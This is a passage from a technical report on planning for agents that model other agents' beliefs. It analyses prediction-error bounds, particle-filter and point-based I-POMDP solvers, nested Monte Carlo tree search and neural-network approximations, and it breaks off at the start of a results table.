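Each step adds the same amount of new error and discounts the earlier error by γ, so the total stays below the sum of that amount divided by 1 − γ and a remainder from the last step that shrinks in proportion to γ^(n−1).

The recurrence bounds the gap between the reward agent i expects and the reward the best plan would get in the true world. The plan i follows may also get less reward than i expects, and the same recurrence bounds that shortfall. Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in the theorem.

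### What the bound comes to

In the ten-state game, j has three actions, i has eight observations and γ is 0.95. The term 3γ|Ω_i|/(1 − γ) is then 456, and for long horizons the bound is

$$2 \times 3 \times 20 \times 457 = 54{,}840$$

times ε_pR_max. But rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, so the best and worst possible totals differ by only 40R_max. The theorem is therefore informative only if ε_p is below about 0.0007. If j departs from the predicted action in some state more than once in about 1,400 visits, the guarantee is weaker than what i knew without any theorem.

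Nearly all of this bound comes from the belief update, and much of it is avoidable. The proof bounds the error for each observation separately and adds up the bounds, as if every observation could be off by the full ε_p at once. But the observation probabilities in any given state add up to 1, so the errors for all observations together are no more than the bound for one. Removing the factor |Ω_i| reduces the total bound from 54,840 to 6,960. With the factor left in, the bound grows when i has more observations to tell states apart. It rises to 68,520 in the version of the game with ten observations, although the planner's lead over its rival grew there.

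### What a linear bound still establishes

The theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as the prediction error does, even though a small change in the prediction can change i's plan abruptly. At the one-shot crossing, a crash has a reward of −100 and waiting has a reward of −1, so i should go only if the chance that j goes is below 0.01. If i predicts 0.009 and the true chance is 0.011, i always goes when it should wait. But going has an expected reward of −1.1, so i loses only 0.1 on average. The loss is small because the two actions are almost equally good near the point where i's choice changes.

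The guaranteed limit on i's loss does not depend on the number of states, and with discounting it stays bounded as the horizon gets longer. Improving the prediction is worthwhile because halving the error halves the most that i can lose.

The more accurate of two predictions can earn less reward. Suppose j goes with probability 0.02. A planner that predicts 0.5 is off by 0.48, but it waits, which is the correct action, and its average reward is −1. A planner that predicts 0 is off by only 0.02, but it goes, and its average reward is −2.

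*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) similarly concludes that, in games such as poker, a player who best-responds to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse, but one whose model is badly wrong can do very poorly. One remedy from earlier work is to plan against an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the planner most. The paper argues that this is too cautious for a player who is fairly confident in the model, and suggests instead checking performance against strategies close to the predicted one.

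### A tighter bound

A more direct argument gives a much smaller bound. The derivation is this report's own, but it combines standard steps. It measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let τ be the largest total variation distance between π_j and π̂_j in any state.

Imagine running the true world and the predicted world side by side from the same starting state, with i following the same policy in both. As long as nothing has differed so far, the two worlds are in the same state, and j's two actions can be drawn together so that they match with probability at least 1 − τ. If they match, the next state and i's observation can be the same too, and so can i's next action. This way of linking two random processes is called a coupling. After t + 1 actions by j, the worlds are still identical with probability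 at least (1 − τ)^(t+1). Until they separate, the rewards are equal. Afterwards they differ by at most 2R_max per step. For any policy π of agent i, let J(π) be its value in the true world and Ĵ(π) its value in the predicted one. Then

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, 2R_{\max}\big[1-(1-\tau)^{t+1}\big] = \frac{2R_{\max}\tau}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\tau)} \le \frac{2R_{\max}\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

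The policy that i computes is the best one in the predicted world. The truly best policy can lose at most this much when it moves from the true world to the predicted one, and i's policy can lose at most this much on the way back. So

$$\text{policy loss} \le \frac{4R_{\max}\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same accounting for a single agent with a wrong model of its environment. They note that the usual recursive proofs count a new share of probability as wrong at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. They instead track the probability that is still right, and prove that the resulting bound on the value of a fixed policy is the best possible. In a game where i sees the state, the middle expression above is their bound with j's errors substituted in. For games with several learning agents, Zhang, Wang and colleagues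 (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, prove a lemma that gives the last expression for |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| after their averaged returns are converted into totals.

With three actions, τ and ε_p are equal. The three gaps in a state have to cancel out, so the largest is as big as the other two together. This makes the bounds for the ten-state game directly comparable:

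| Bound on policy loss (γ = 0.95, R_max = 1) | At an error of 0.01 | Informative for errors below |
|---|---|---|
| Hoang and Low: 54,840 ε_p | 548 | 0.0007 |
| The same without the factor for observations: 6,960 ε_p | 70 | 0.006 |
| Coupling, linear form: 1,600 τ | 16 | 0.025 |
| Coupling, full form: 80τ/(0.05 + 0.95τ) | 13.4 | 0.048 |

The bound remains large because small prediction errors can cause large losses of reward. Suppose i must commit to one of two roads. The shared road gives a reward of 1 per step and the private road gives 0.99. Agent i predicts that j will leave the shared road alone, but at each step j has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking it, after which i loses 1 per step for good. With γ = 0.95, i takes the shared road expecting 20 and gets 13.3 on average, when the private road would have given 19.8. So i loses a third of its reward through an error of one percentage point,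 which is about half the loss possible under the coupling bound.

The coupling bound also covers a case that the original theorem leaves out, in which i updates its belief using its prediction of j's strategy. Hoang and Low calculate the reward of i's policy as though i updated its belief using j's true strategy, which i doesn't know. In play, i has to use its prediction, so its belief can drift away from the correct one and lead it to choose an action that suits the wrong belief. The bound still applies because the coupling argument treats i's policy as a rule from what i has seen to what it does next, whether or not the beliefs i forms along the way are correct. This holds provided that i's starting belief is right and its plan is correct about whether it will see j's actions.

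Zhang and colleagues use a related bound to decide how long to rely on each opponent model. Their agent learns partly from simulated play, and it uses less accurate models for fewer steps. If the longest simulation is ten steps and one opponent's model has three times the error of the best one, the agent uses that model for three steps and queries the real opponent for its actions in the remaining seven, which requires an opponent that responds to queries.

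### How errors climb the levels

So far we have taken the error in π̂_j as given. In a Nested-MDP, π̂_j comes from a chain of best responses in which each level receives a policy, not a value, from the levels below. The reassuring argument about the crossing then no longer applies. Agent j goes if it expects i to go with probability 0.009, but waits if it expects 0.011. An error of 0.002 in i's estimate of what j expects can therefore make i completely wrong about what j does.

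The difference between j's two choices is worth only 0.1 to j, but it can be worth 100 to i, because they crash if i predicts that j will wait and j goes. When the modelled agents are exact best responders, no multiple of the error at one level can bound the error at the next.

A common way to smooth out the jump is a softmax choice, which Tejwani and colleagues also use in their Social MDPs:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(s,a')}}$$

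The number λ is called the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In *DICE*, a study of how teams of language models coordinate, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that the total variation distance between two softmax choices is at most λ/2 times the largest change in the action values. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses the same constant to show that smoothed best responses in games with many states change gradually with beliefs about the other players.

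By the coupling argument, an error of τ_l in the policy at level l changes the action values one level up by at most 2R_maxτ_l/(1 − γ)². Multiplying by λ/2 gives the growth of the error per level in a strict hierarchy:

$$\tau_{l+1} \le \frac{\lambda R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\tau_l$$

If the factor is 3, an error of 0.01 could reach 0.27 after three levels. When a level mixes several lower ones, the weighted average of their errors replaces τ_l, so an error in one level counts only in proportion to its weight.

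The error is guaranteed to shrink only if the factor is below 1, which is a strict condition. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, λ has to be below 1/400. Total rewards differ by at most 40, so such an agent chooses almost at random, picking its best action at most about 1.1 times as often as its worst.

Errors can grow when the factor is above 1, but large growth requires an agent that is close to indifferent between its options. At the crossing with λ = 1, the factor is 100. If j expects i to go with probability 0.009, j goes with probability 0.525, and if j expects 0.011, it goes with probability 0.475, so an error of 0.002 grows 25-fold to 0.05. One level further up, i faces roughly an even chance of a crash if it goes, whichever prediction j made. It is therefore almost certain to wait, and the error practically disappears.

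Researchers studying repeated softmax responses find similar thresholds. Their iterations resemble a strict hierarchy because each response is computed against the previous one. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that in zero-sum games with a single payoff table, the responses converge if the temperature 1/λ is more than half a matrix norm of the table. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) proposes raising λ gradually from zero and stopping when the responses become unstable. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their stability condition can be too conservative for language models, and use it mainly as a design guide.

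If a hierarchy is stable because each level damps the errors from the levels below, each level also damps everything else about those lower levels. Agents at high levels therefore behave almost identically whatever model lies at the bottom, so the guarantee is strongest where the choice of level hardly matters.

In the guessing game, for example, if people who guess at random average 60 instead of 50, the level-0 answer rises from 33.3 to 40, but the level-3 answer rises only from 9.9 to 11.9. In *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2006) prove a similar general result for equilibrium play. They assume that a player's best response changes by at most b times the change in the player's beliefs about the others' actions. If b is below 1, mistakes in beliefs about beliefs beyond the k-th order change the player's action by at most a constant times b^k.

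Their main example is a market with two firms that each choose how much to produce. A firm that expects its rival to produce one more unit cuts its own output by half a unit, so b is one half, and ten orders of belief determine its output to within about a thousandth of the largest possible output. In a similar game with b above 1, the influence of higher-order beliefs grows with each order, and a model that gets them wrong can make badly wrong predictions. Exact best responses in a Nested-MDP have no finite b, because the action can jump after an arbitrarily small change in beliefs.

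### Do more levels add error or remove it?

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, argue that more levels do both. Their agent starts with a neural network fitted to its opponents' observed moves. It then simulates the game to find the opponent's best reply to an agent that relies on this model, and trains a second model towards that reply. Repeating the process gives a series of models, and the agent weights them by how well each explains the opponent's recent moves. (Their level 0 is thus a learned model of real opponents, unlike the level-0 planner elsewhere in this report.)

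Let E_m be the gap between the value that the agent expects under the level-m model and the true value. Let D_m be the gap between the values under levels m and m − 1, with D_0 = E_0. With weights α_m on M models, Yu and colleagues show that

$$\sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \alpha_m E_m \le \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} D_m \sum_{l=m}^{M-1} \alpha_l$$

They then bound each D_m by the difference between the transitions that the two models imply, and conclude that error accumulates as the number of levels increases.

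The error bound accumulates over levels even if the error itself does not. This is because the bound uses the fact that the distance from level m to the truth is at most the distance from level 0 to the truth plus all the steps in between. Suppose the true value is 10 and the models at levels 0, 1 and 2 give 4, 7 and 10. The level-2 model is right, but its bound is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12, twice the bound for level 0. The theorem also takes the gaps between levels as given, so it does not show how a mistake in one model changes the next. The softmax factor measures that effect.

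The argument for more levels is that a larger set of models is more likely to include one that fits the opponent. Yu and colleagues assume that the opponent follows one of the models, each with a known probability, and state that the mixture of models is closest to the opponent on average when its weights equal those probabilities. They add that weights updated by Bayes' rule approach the right values as the agent sees more moves.

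The statement about the weights is true for squared distances, but not for distances in general. If two models have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, using those probabilities as weights gives an average distance of 0.18 times the distance between the models, while putting all the weight on the more likely model gives 0.10 times that distance. This correction doesn't affect the broader point that an agent can't learn that its opponent is at level 2 if none of its models is at level 2.

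Yu and colleagues' experiments support using a small number of levels. In a one-on-one football game with the agent as goalkeeper, the full method won 64 per cent of the time against opponents that model the agent, compared with 31 per cent for the best competing method. The version without recursion did about as well as the full method against opponents with fixed policies, but worse against those that learn or reason. Performance was similar with two, three or four models in the simpler of the two test games, and with two or three in the football game. Yu and colleagues recommend two or three models, since adding more increases computation and brings little benefit.

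### Four sources of error

A single number such as ε_p or τ combines errors that have different causes. Suppose i predicts that a car will wait, but it goes. The driver may not have seen i, or may reason at a different level from the one i assumed. The level-0 model may also be wrong to assume that the driver expects others to act randomly, or i's program may have stopped computing too soon. A designer can separate these causes in simulation by correcting one part of the model at a time.

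An error in the level-0 model passes through every later level, so adding levels does not repair it. Its effect depends on how close the level-0 agent is to switching actions. At the crossing, a level-0 car waits whenever it gives the other car more than a 1 per cent chance of going, so it still waits if the 50 per cent assumption is replaced with 20 per cent. In the narrow passage, the same replacement reversed the decision at every level of a strict hierarchy. Yu and colleagues built their lowest model from training opponents that differed from the test opponents, and the weights did not always settle on the level that matched the opponent's type. They attribute this to the lowest model and to errors in the simulated environment, both of which made the higher models inaccurate too.

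**Wrong level weights.** If the policies at each level are right and only the weights are wrong, τ is at most the total variation distance between the weights i uses and the correct ones. For example, if i weights two levels equally but nine in ten opponents are at the lower level, τ is at most 0.4. But the weights are also used in the mixtures at lower levels, where a small change in them can change a best response. Even weights that are right for the population can give wrong predictions about an individual j, because i cannot learn j's level from j's moves with a Nested-MDP.

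**Ignored beliefs.** When j acts on a belief, it may choose different actions in the same state, so its true strategy cannot be written as π_j(s, a_j) and ε_p is undefined. The coupling argument still works if τ is defined as the largest distance between the prediction and j's action probabilities given the history of the game so far. In the search for the wreck, a crew whose sonar is right 70 per cent of the time departs from the prediction 30 per cent of the time, so τ is 0.3. In the tiger game, τ is 1. Hoang and Low's theorem on full observation limits the gap in j's action values, so it does not limit τ. Neither more computation nor better weights help, because every policy in the mixture makes the same assumption about what j sees.

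**Inexact solving.** An approximate solution can do harm in two places, one of which is i's own plan. If that plan falls short of the best plan in the predicted world by η, the policy loss increases by at most η, with no amplification.

An inexact solution for a lower level is more dangerous, because it can put the wrong action into the policy that i uses to predict j. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a hundred passes of value iteration starting from zero leave the action values off by up to 0.12, so two actions whose values are less than 0.24 apart may be ranked in the wrong order. An agent that takes the worse action loses little reward, but the level above gets an entirely wrong prediction for that state. Exact ties also cause prediction errors, even when the values are computed exactly, because i assumes that j picks among its best actions at random, while a real j may always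 pick the same one.

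## Sampling the other agent's beliefs at every level

Agent i has to keep j's beliefs in its model to avoid the errors that come from ignoring them. Agent j could hold any of infinitely many beliefs, so i tracks a sample.

### A filter inside a filter

Sampling nested beliefs builds on the particle filter, a standard way to approximate a belief with a set of particles, each of which is one guess at the state. An agent alone in the tiger game could start with 1,000 particles, half of them with the tiger on the left. After a growl from the left, it gives each left particle a weight of 0.85 and each right particle a weight of 0.15, then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to the weights. About 850 of these have the tiger on the left, which matches the exact belief of 0.85.

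In the interactive particle filter of Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, each particle holds a state and a model of j, including j's belief. At level 1, agent i updates N particles like this:

1. For each particle, solve j's planning problem from the belief in that particle, and draw j's action from the best ones.
2. Draw the next state, given both agents' actions.
3. For each observation that j could now receive, make a copy of the particle and update j's belief in it.
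4. Weight each copy by the probability of j's observation times the probability of what i actually observed.
5. Draw N new particles from the copies in proportion to their weights.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this with two particles, one for each tiger position, with j's belief at 0.5 in both. Agent j listens and may hear a growl from either side, so the two particles become four. After i hears a growl from the left and no creak, the weights are 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, exactly as in the full I-POMDP update. The error comes in step 5. Both new particles have the tiger on the left with probability 0.72, and i then becomes certain that the tiger is there, when it should believe this with probability 0.85. As the number of particles N grows, these errors shrink and the filter approaches the exact update.

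In step 3, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prefer to try every observation j could receive. Drawing just one would take less computation, but with few particles, j's less likely observations would tend to drop out of the sample, along with the beliefs they lead to.

At level 2, j's belief is itself a set of N particles, each containing a model of i, so step 3 has to run a complete level-1 filter for every particle and every observation. With 100 particles per set, a level-3 agent must track more than a million particles. In the tiger game with 1,000 particles, one belief update took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2, about 2,100 times as long. The level-2 filter also needed many more particles to reach the same accuracy. It was still faster than a grid of evenly spaced beliefs, which took 77 minutes in Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's tests.

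### How far ahead the sampled planner can look

To plan, i builds a tree from its current belief, with a branch for every action it could take and every observation it could receive. It runs the filter along each branch, then works back from the end, replacing the sums in the Bellman equation with averages over the particles. In the tiger game i has three actions and six possible observations, so each belief leads to 18 others, and there are 104,976 beliefs four steps ahead.

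Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz tested the planner at level 1 on the tiger game and two other problems. In the machine maintenance problem, two agents run a machine with two parts that can fail, and at each step they choose to manufacture, examine the product, inspect the machine or repair it. In the reconnaissance problem, a drone searches a 3 by 3 grid for a target that may move if it suspects the drone is near, so the drone tracks what the target believes about the drone's position. The reconnaissance problem has 36 physical states, compared with two in the tiger game and three in machine maintenance.

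| Problem | Method | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Grid | 38 s | 11 min 22 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| Tiger | Particles | 1.4 s | 1 min 44 s | 19 min 17 s | out of memory |
| Machine | Grid | 5 min 27 s | 20 min 46 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| Machine | Particles | 5.8 s | 35 s | 3 min 25 s | 17 min 58 s |
| Drone | Particles | 8 min 50 s | 20 min 59 s | out of memory | – |

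(The drone's three-step plan used 100 particles instead of 500, so its two times are not directly comparable.)

Sampling j's beliefs reduces the work at each node of the tree but not the number of nodes, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also sampled i's future observations when building the tree. This extended the tiger plan to seven steps, computed in just under 12 minutes. The drone plan took two hours and gained only one step, because the drone has just three possible observations and a sample usually includes most of them.

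### What the error bound guarantees

For one level of nesting, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz bound the gap between the sampled value of a t-step plan and the exact value:

$$\|\tilde V_t - V_t\| \le \frac{1-\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\Big[2(1-\delta)\,\epsilon + \delta D\Big], \qquad D = \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \quad \epsilon = D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

A standard inequality for averages of random samples shows that the average over N particles is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For the remaining cases, the proof uses the worst possible error, D. Each step of the plan adds this much error again and discounts the error already accumulated. Halving ε takes four times as many particles, because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

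If the designer sets δ to 1 − γ, the second term alone is as large as the maximum difference in value between any two t-step plans, so the bound is useless however many particles i has. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz chose δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, which meets this condition. Their published bounds are lower than the formula gives, presumably because values over two or three steps span a much narrower range than D.

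| Problem and horizon | Particles | Worst observed error | Published bound | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 2 steps | 100 | 5.61 | 64.73 | 209 |
| Tiger, 2 steps | 1,000 | 0 | 41.53 | 209 |
| Tiger, 3 steps | 100 | 4.39 | 120.90 | 298.1 |
| Tiger, 3 steps | 1,000 | 2.76 | 77.57 | 298.1 |
| Machine, 3 steps | 100 | 0.46 | 8.79 | 12.61 |
| Machine, 3 steps | 1,000 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 12.61 |

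The proof also has a gap. Its inequality holds for a plan chosen before the particles are drawn, but the planner picks the plan that scores best on those particles, and a plan can score well by luck. A bound covering all 2,187 two-step plans in the tiger game at once would fix this, and its ε would be only about 1.9 times as large. The gap hardly matters in practice because the observed errors are far below the bounds.

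Above level 1 there is no useful bound. A level-1 agent's model of j contains a level-0 belief, which the filter updates exactly. At level 2 the filter samples j's belief too, so i may predict j's action wrongly. Suppose a level-1 j is 90.1 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left and has one step to play. It should open the right-hand door, since its threshold is 90 per cent. If i represents this belief with 100 particles, there is a 40 per cent chance that fewer than 90 of them have the tiger on the left, in which case i predicts that j will listen. With 1,000 particles the sampled belief is much closer to the true one, but the chance of a wrong prediction is 43 per cent.

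The same jump lets small errors grow in a Nested-MDP. The sampled planner is partly protected from it because i averages over many particles, each with its own sample of j's belief. In this example, i would assign a probability of about 0.6 to j opening the door, which is wrong, but less wrong than a confident prediction that j listens.

### One plan for many starting beliefs

The particle planner plans from one known starting belief and must be rerun for any other. Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, developed an alternative that computes a plan in advance for any starting belief of i. Doshi and Perez (2008) published it as *Generalized Point Based Value Iteration for Interactive POMDPs*. The method extends point-based value iteration, which I-POMDP Lite also uses to plan from a sample of beliefs.

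The designer first picks a few candidate starting beliefs for j. The program lists every belief j could reach from these within the planning horizon and pairs each one with each physical state, which gives a finite list of interactive states. It solves j's planning problem by the same method one level down to find what j would do in each interactive state, then improves i's plan step by step at the sampled beliefs. With N sampled beliefs at each level, it keeps at most N(l + 1) value vectors for a level-l agent.

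In the tiger and machine problems, with five candidate beliefs for j and ten sampled beliefs for i, the point-based method reached a given average reward faster than the particle planner at both level 1 and level 2. The particle planner's time includes ten runs, one for each starting belief, while the point-based method needed only a single run. This comparison is fair when i's starting belief is unknown, but an agent that knows its starting belief would need only one run of the particle planner.

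Perez Barrenechea also found little difference in reward between level 1 and level 2 for the same number of starting beliefs, although level 2 took far more computation. The suggested explanation is that deeper models need more sampled beliefs before they increase the reward. Another possibility is that deeper reasoning doesn't help in these two problems.

The list of interactive states grows with every step of the horizon. In Hoang and Low's ten-state game, each of j's beliefs leads to 24 others, so one starting belief produces 1 + 24 + 576 = 601 beliefs over two steps. Pairing each belief with each of the ten states gives 6,010 interactive states. Eleven starting beliefs would give exactly the published total of 66,110, and the total of 102,410 for the version with ten observations is also consistent with 11. At a horizon of ten steps, which I-POMDP Lite handled in under half a minute,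 the list would have about seven quadrillion interactive states.

### When j's true belief is not on the list

The method also requires i's starting belief to give a positive probability to every sequence of observations that could really occur. This is the absolute continuity condition, and the simplest way to meet it is to include j's true starting belief among the candidates.

Suppose creaks in the tiger game were perfectly reliable, and i considered only one starting belief for j, 0.5. In fact j heard a growl before the game began and starts out 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. Both agents listen, and j hears another growl from the left. It is now 97 per cent sure, so at the second step it opens the right-hand door, and i hears the creak. A j that started at 0.5 would still be listening, so every interactive state i considers gives the creak a probability of zero. The update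 therefore multiplies every probability by zero, and the results cannot be rescaled to sum to one.

With several candidate beliefs, the probability disappears in stages, as each surprising action rules out some of them. Hoang and Low saw this when they removed the opponent's true belief from the list. After a few steps, agent i's belief had vanished, i was indifferent between its actions, and its rewards turned negative. In the matches they reported, they always kept the true belief on the list, which gave the I-POMDP player information it would rarely have against a real opponent.

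Noise prevents the collapse but can hide the mistake. With the usual 90 per cent accuracy for creaks, i can treat the creak as misheard, and no finite sequence of observations is impossible. If i hears growls from the left at both steps, it becomes 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left and expects to earn 6.7 by opening the right-hand door. But j's move has sent the tiger to a random side, so only the second growl is evidence of where it is now. The correct probability is 0.85, and opening the door loses 6.5 on average.

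A longer list is safer but makes the planning problem larger. *Incorporating Inference into Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, by Chen, Doshi and colleagues, describes a method that instead keeps the list short and uses the agent's observations to revise it during play, with a probabilistic bound on the remaining error.

*Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) represents j by a finite-state controller instead of listing j's beliefs. Each node of the controller specifies an action and the next node for each observation. Each belief j might hold corresponds to a node that is good enough for it, so i only needs to track j's current node. The number of interactive states is the number of physical states times the number of nodes, whatever the horizon. The method improves j's controller along with i's, since a poor controller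 for j would give poor predictions. It found good plans in proportionately less time than the best earlier approximation, although the search can get stuck on a controller that no small change improves.

### Searching from the present belief

Most of the situations covered by a complete plan never arise. Monte Carlo tree search avoids planning for them by simulating many games from the current belief. It records the average reward that followed each action and uses more of the later simulations to try the actions that have done well.

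*Online Planning for Interactive-POMDPs using Nested Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Schwartz, Zhou and Kurniawati, 2022) applied this to nested beliefs. Its planner, which outperformed I-POMDP Lite, has a tree for each reasoning level. A level-2 simulation takes j's moves from the level-1 tree, which in turn takes i's moves from the level-0 tree. Because each tree covers what its agent might have observed, j's move can depend on j's own history. A level-3 planner needs four trees, whereas the particle filter's nested samples multiply at each level.

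Schwartz's released code, *i-ntmcp*, contains the two kinds of game used in the tests, Runner-Chaser (on grids of three sizes) and Pursuit-Evasion. Schwartz reports that the planner handled 88,000 states, compared with 36 in the drone problem, and reached much deeper reasoning levels than earlier methods. Long horizons are still difficult. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* notes that the beliefs i has to consider multiply with each additional step and agent.

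Schwartz's next planner replaced nested reasoning with a probability distribution over a fixed set of policies for the other agents. Its largest test had four agents and about 10¹⁴ states. The planner can identify which of these policies another agent is following, but it doesn't derive new ones from that agent's goals and beliefs.

### Tracking what a person thinks the agent knows

Some recent work uses nested beliefs without solving the planning problem. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a computer learner for a card-sorting game. A human teacher knows a rule, such as "red cards go in bin 1 and blue cards in bin 2", and teaches it by placing one card at a time. After each card, the learner comments on what it has understood.

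The learner is at level 2 and keeps probabilities over the possible rules and over models of the teacher. Each model includes what the teacher thinks the learner believes. A level-1 learner would gain nothing over a level-0 one here, because the teacher's belief about the rule always matches the rule. The useful uncertainty is about what the teacher thinks the learner believes, since the teacher may wrongly assume that the learner has already ruled out the other rules.

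The models of the teacher include two common biases. People tend to keep showing typical examples of the rule, neglecting cards that would eliminate other rules, and to look for feedback that confirms what they expect. When the teacher's choice of cards suggests a mistaken view of what the learner knows, the learner corrects it, for example by stating that the teacher seems to want the learner to know that the class is shape, but that the class could still be fill. With a simulated biased teacher, the learner eventually assigned a probability of 0.99 to the correct model of the teacher.

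Callaghan and colleagues then ran the game with people and analysed results from 30 participants, each of whom taught three versions of the learner, one at level 2 and two at level 0. The level-0 versions could also make two statements at once, either at random or when the level-2 model would have, so that the level-2 learner would not have an advantage merely from saying more. Participants placed significantly more informative cards when teaching the level-2 learner.

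The learner avoids the main computation in an I-POMDP by updating its beliefs without working out a long-term plan. Its designers wrote the possible statements by hand and used experiments to set the threshold for correcting the teacher. Skipping the planning works when the agent has few things to say and the benefit of saying them comes quickly. An agent that had to mislead an opponent now for an advantage ten moves later would still need to plan.

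### When j's belief changes the right action

The extra computation helps only if j would act differently in the same state depending on what it has observed. In the example of the parked lorry that hides i's car from j at the intersection, suppose that j has already seen i on the approach in four encounters out of five. j waits if it knows that i is there and goes otherwise. i's reward is -1 for waiting and -100 for a crash.

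With a level-1 Nested-MDP, i always goes and loses 20 on average. A planner that predicts a 20 per cent chance of j going always waits and loses 1. A planner that tracks whether j had a clear view of the approach goes in four cases out of five and waits in the fifth, for an average loss of 0.2. Most of the improvement comes from dropping the assumption that j sees everything, which requires only a single well-chosen probability. Tracking j's belief reduces the average loss by a further 0.8, but only if i has some evidence of what j saw.

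Agent i may be slow to get that evidence, since i often learns little about j while i is still unsure of the state. Sonu and Doshi therefore have i plan at first as if it were alone, which is much faster, and switch to modelling j later.

Modelling j's belief matters more when i can change it. Suppose i can sound its horn, at a penalty of 0.5, to make sure j knows i is there. The horn has no value in a Nested-MDP, which assumes j already sees i. It also has no value to a planner with a fixed 20 per cent prediction, because i's actions cannot change that prediction. A planner that models j's belief predicts that j will wait after hearing the horn. It therefore sounds the horn whenever j has not seen i, then goes, and its average loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

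## Neural networks that replace the nested computation

The planners described so far solve the nested models again for each new problem, and some do so at every step of play. Training a neural network can do much of this work in advance. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit many example problems. The trained network can then handle a new problem quickly, though its answers may be poor if the problem differs from the examples.

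Neural networks that replace the nested computation differ in how much of the hierarchy they keep. Zhang and Doshi's sIPOMDPLite-net keeps the whole structure of I-POMDP Lite and learns the model's probabilities and rewards. At the other extreme, a network that learns to cook with a partner keeps little more than the order of the levels.

### Value iteration as layers of a network

Each pass of value iteration repeats the same few operations in every state, starting with an average over the values of the possible next states. On a grid where robots move one cell at a time, that average covers only neighbouring cells and uses the same probabilities everywhere. A convolution, a standard layer in image-processing networks, performs this kind of operation by sliding a small table of weights, called a kernel, across an image. If the kernel holds the transition probabilities, K such layers carry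 out K passes of value iteration, and the network can learn the probabilities from examples.

Earlier researchers had built value iteration networks for a single agent. Zhang and Doshi extend the idea to two agents with three connected modules:

1. The nested MDP module predicts j. It starts from a uniform policy for i, runs value iteration from j's side, and turns the resulting action values into probabilities with a softmax. For a deeper hierarchy, the designer would stack more copies, alternating between the agents.
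2. The belief update module revises i's belief about the state, using both agents' actions and i's observation.
3. The planning module runs value iteration from i's side, then weights the action values by the belief and the prediction, as QMDP does for one agent:

$$q(a_i) = \sum_{s,a_j} b(s)\,\hat\pi_j(s,a_j)\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$$

A final softmax turns these values into i's action probabilities.

The softmax replaces the exact best response because training needs an output that changes gradually with the weights. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. With an exact best response, a small change usually has no effect and occasionally makes the policy jump. A softmax always changes slightly, which shows which way to adjust the weight. The drawback is that the modelled j no longer takes its best action every time.

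Two robots on a 12 by 12 grid can be in up to 20,736 joint positions. To keep the network manageable, Zhang and Doshi assume sparse interactions, meaning that the robots affect each other only in a few situations. A function X equals 1 in those situations and 0 elsewhere, and the transition function becomes

$$T(s,a_i,a_j,s') = \big[1-X(s,a_i,a_j)\big]\,t_i(s_i,a_i,s_i')\,t_j(s_j,a_j,s_j') + X(s,a_i,a_j)\,T^{+}(s,a_i,a_j,s')$$

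Here t_i and t_j describe how each robot moves on its own, and T⁺ describes how both move when they interact. Rewards are split in the same way. With six actions per robot and moves of one cell, the two separate kernels each have 9 numbers per action, or 108 in total. The joint kernel has 81 numbers for each of the 36 action pairs, or 2,916 in total, but it only has to be accurate where X is 1. The network does not learn X, so the designer has to know in advance where the robots interact.

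### From small grids to building maps

The test problem, Tiger-grid, extends the tiger game to a map. Two robots move among randomly placed obstacles. Every free cell has a door, and one door has gold behind it. Agent i knows the map and where the gold is, but has only a belief about where the two robots are. It can move in four directions, open the door in its cell, or listen. When it listens, it observes which of the four neighbouring cells are blocked, with a 1 per cent chance of error in each direction. The reward is −0.2 for listening, −0.5 for moving, −5 for opening a wrong door, −10 for hitting an obstacle and 10 for finding the gold. When either robot opens the right door, both robots land in random neighbouring cells, and this is the only way they affect each other.

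Zhang and Doshi solved the I-POMDP Lite model on 10,000 random 6 by 6 grids, ten times each with different starting conditions, and trained the network to reproduce the solution's actions. They tested it on larger grids without further training. Before testing it on four maps made from laser scans of real buildings, they trained it further on 10 by 10 and 12 by 12 grids. A run succeeds if i opens the right door at least once and hits an obstacle at most once. IA2C, the third method in the table, learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. It does not receive the map, so Zhang and Doshi had to train it on the same grids they tested it on.

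| Map | I-POMDP Lite (the expert) | sIPOMDPLite-net | IA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
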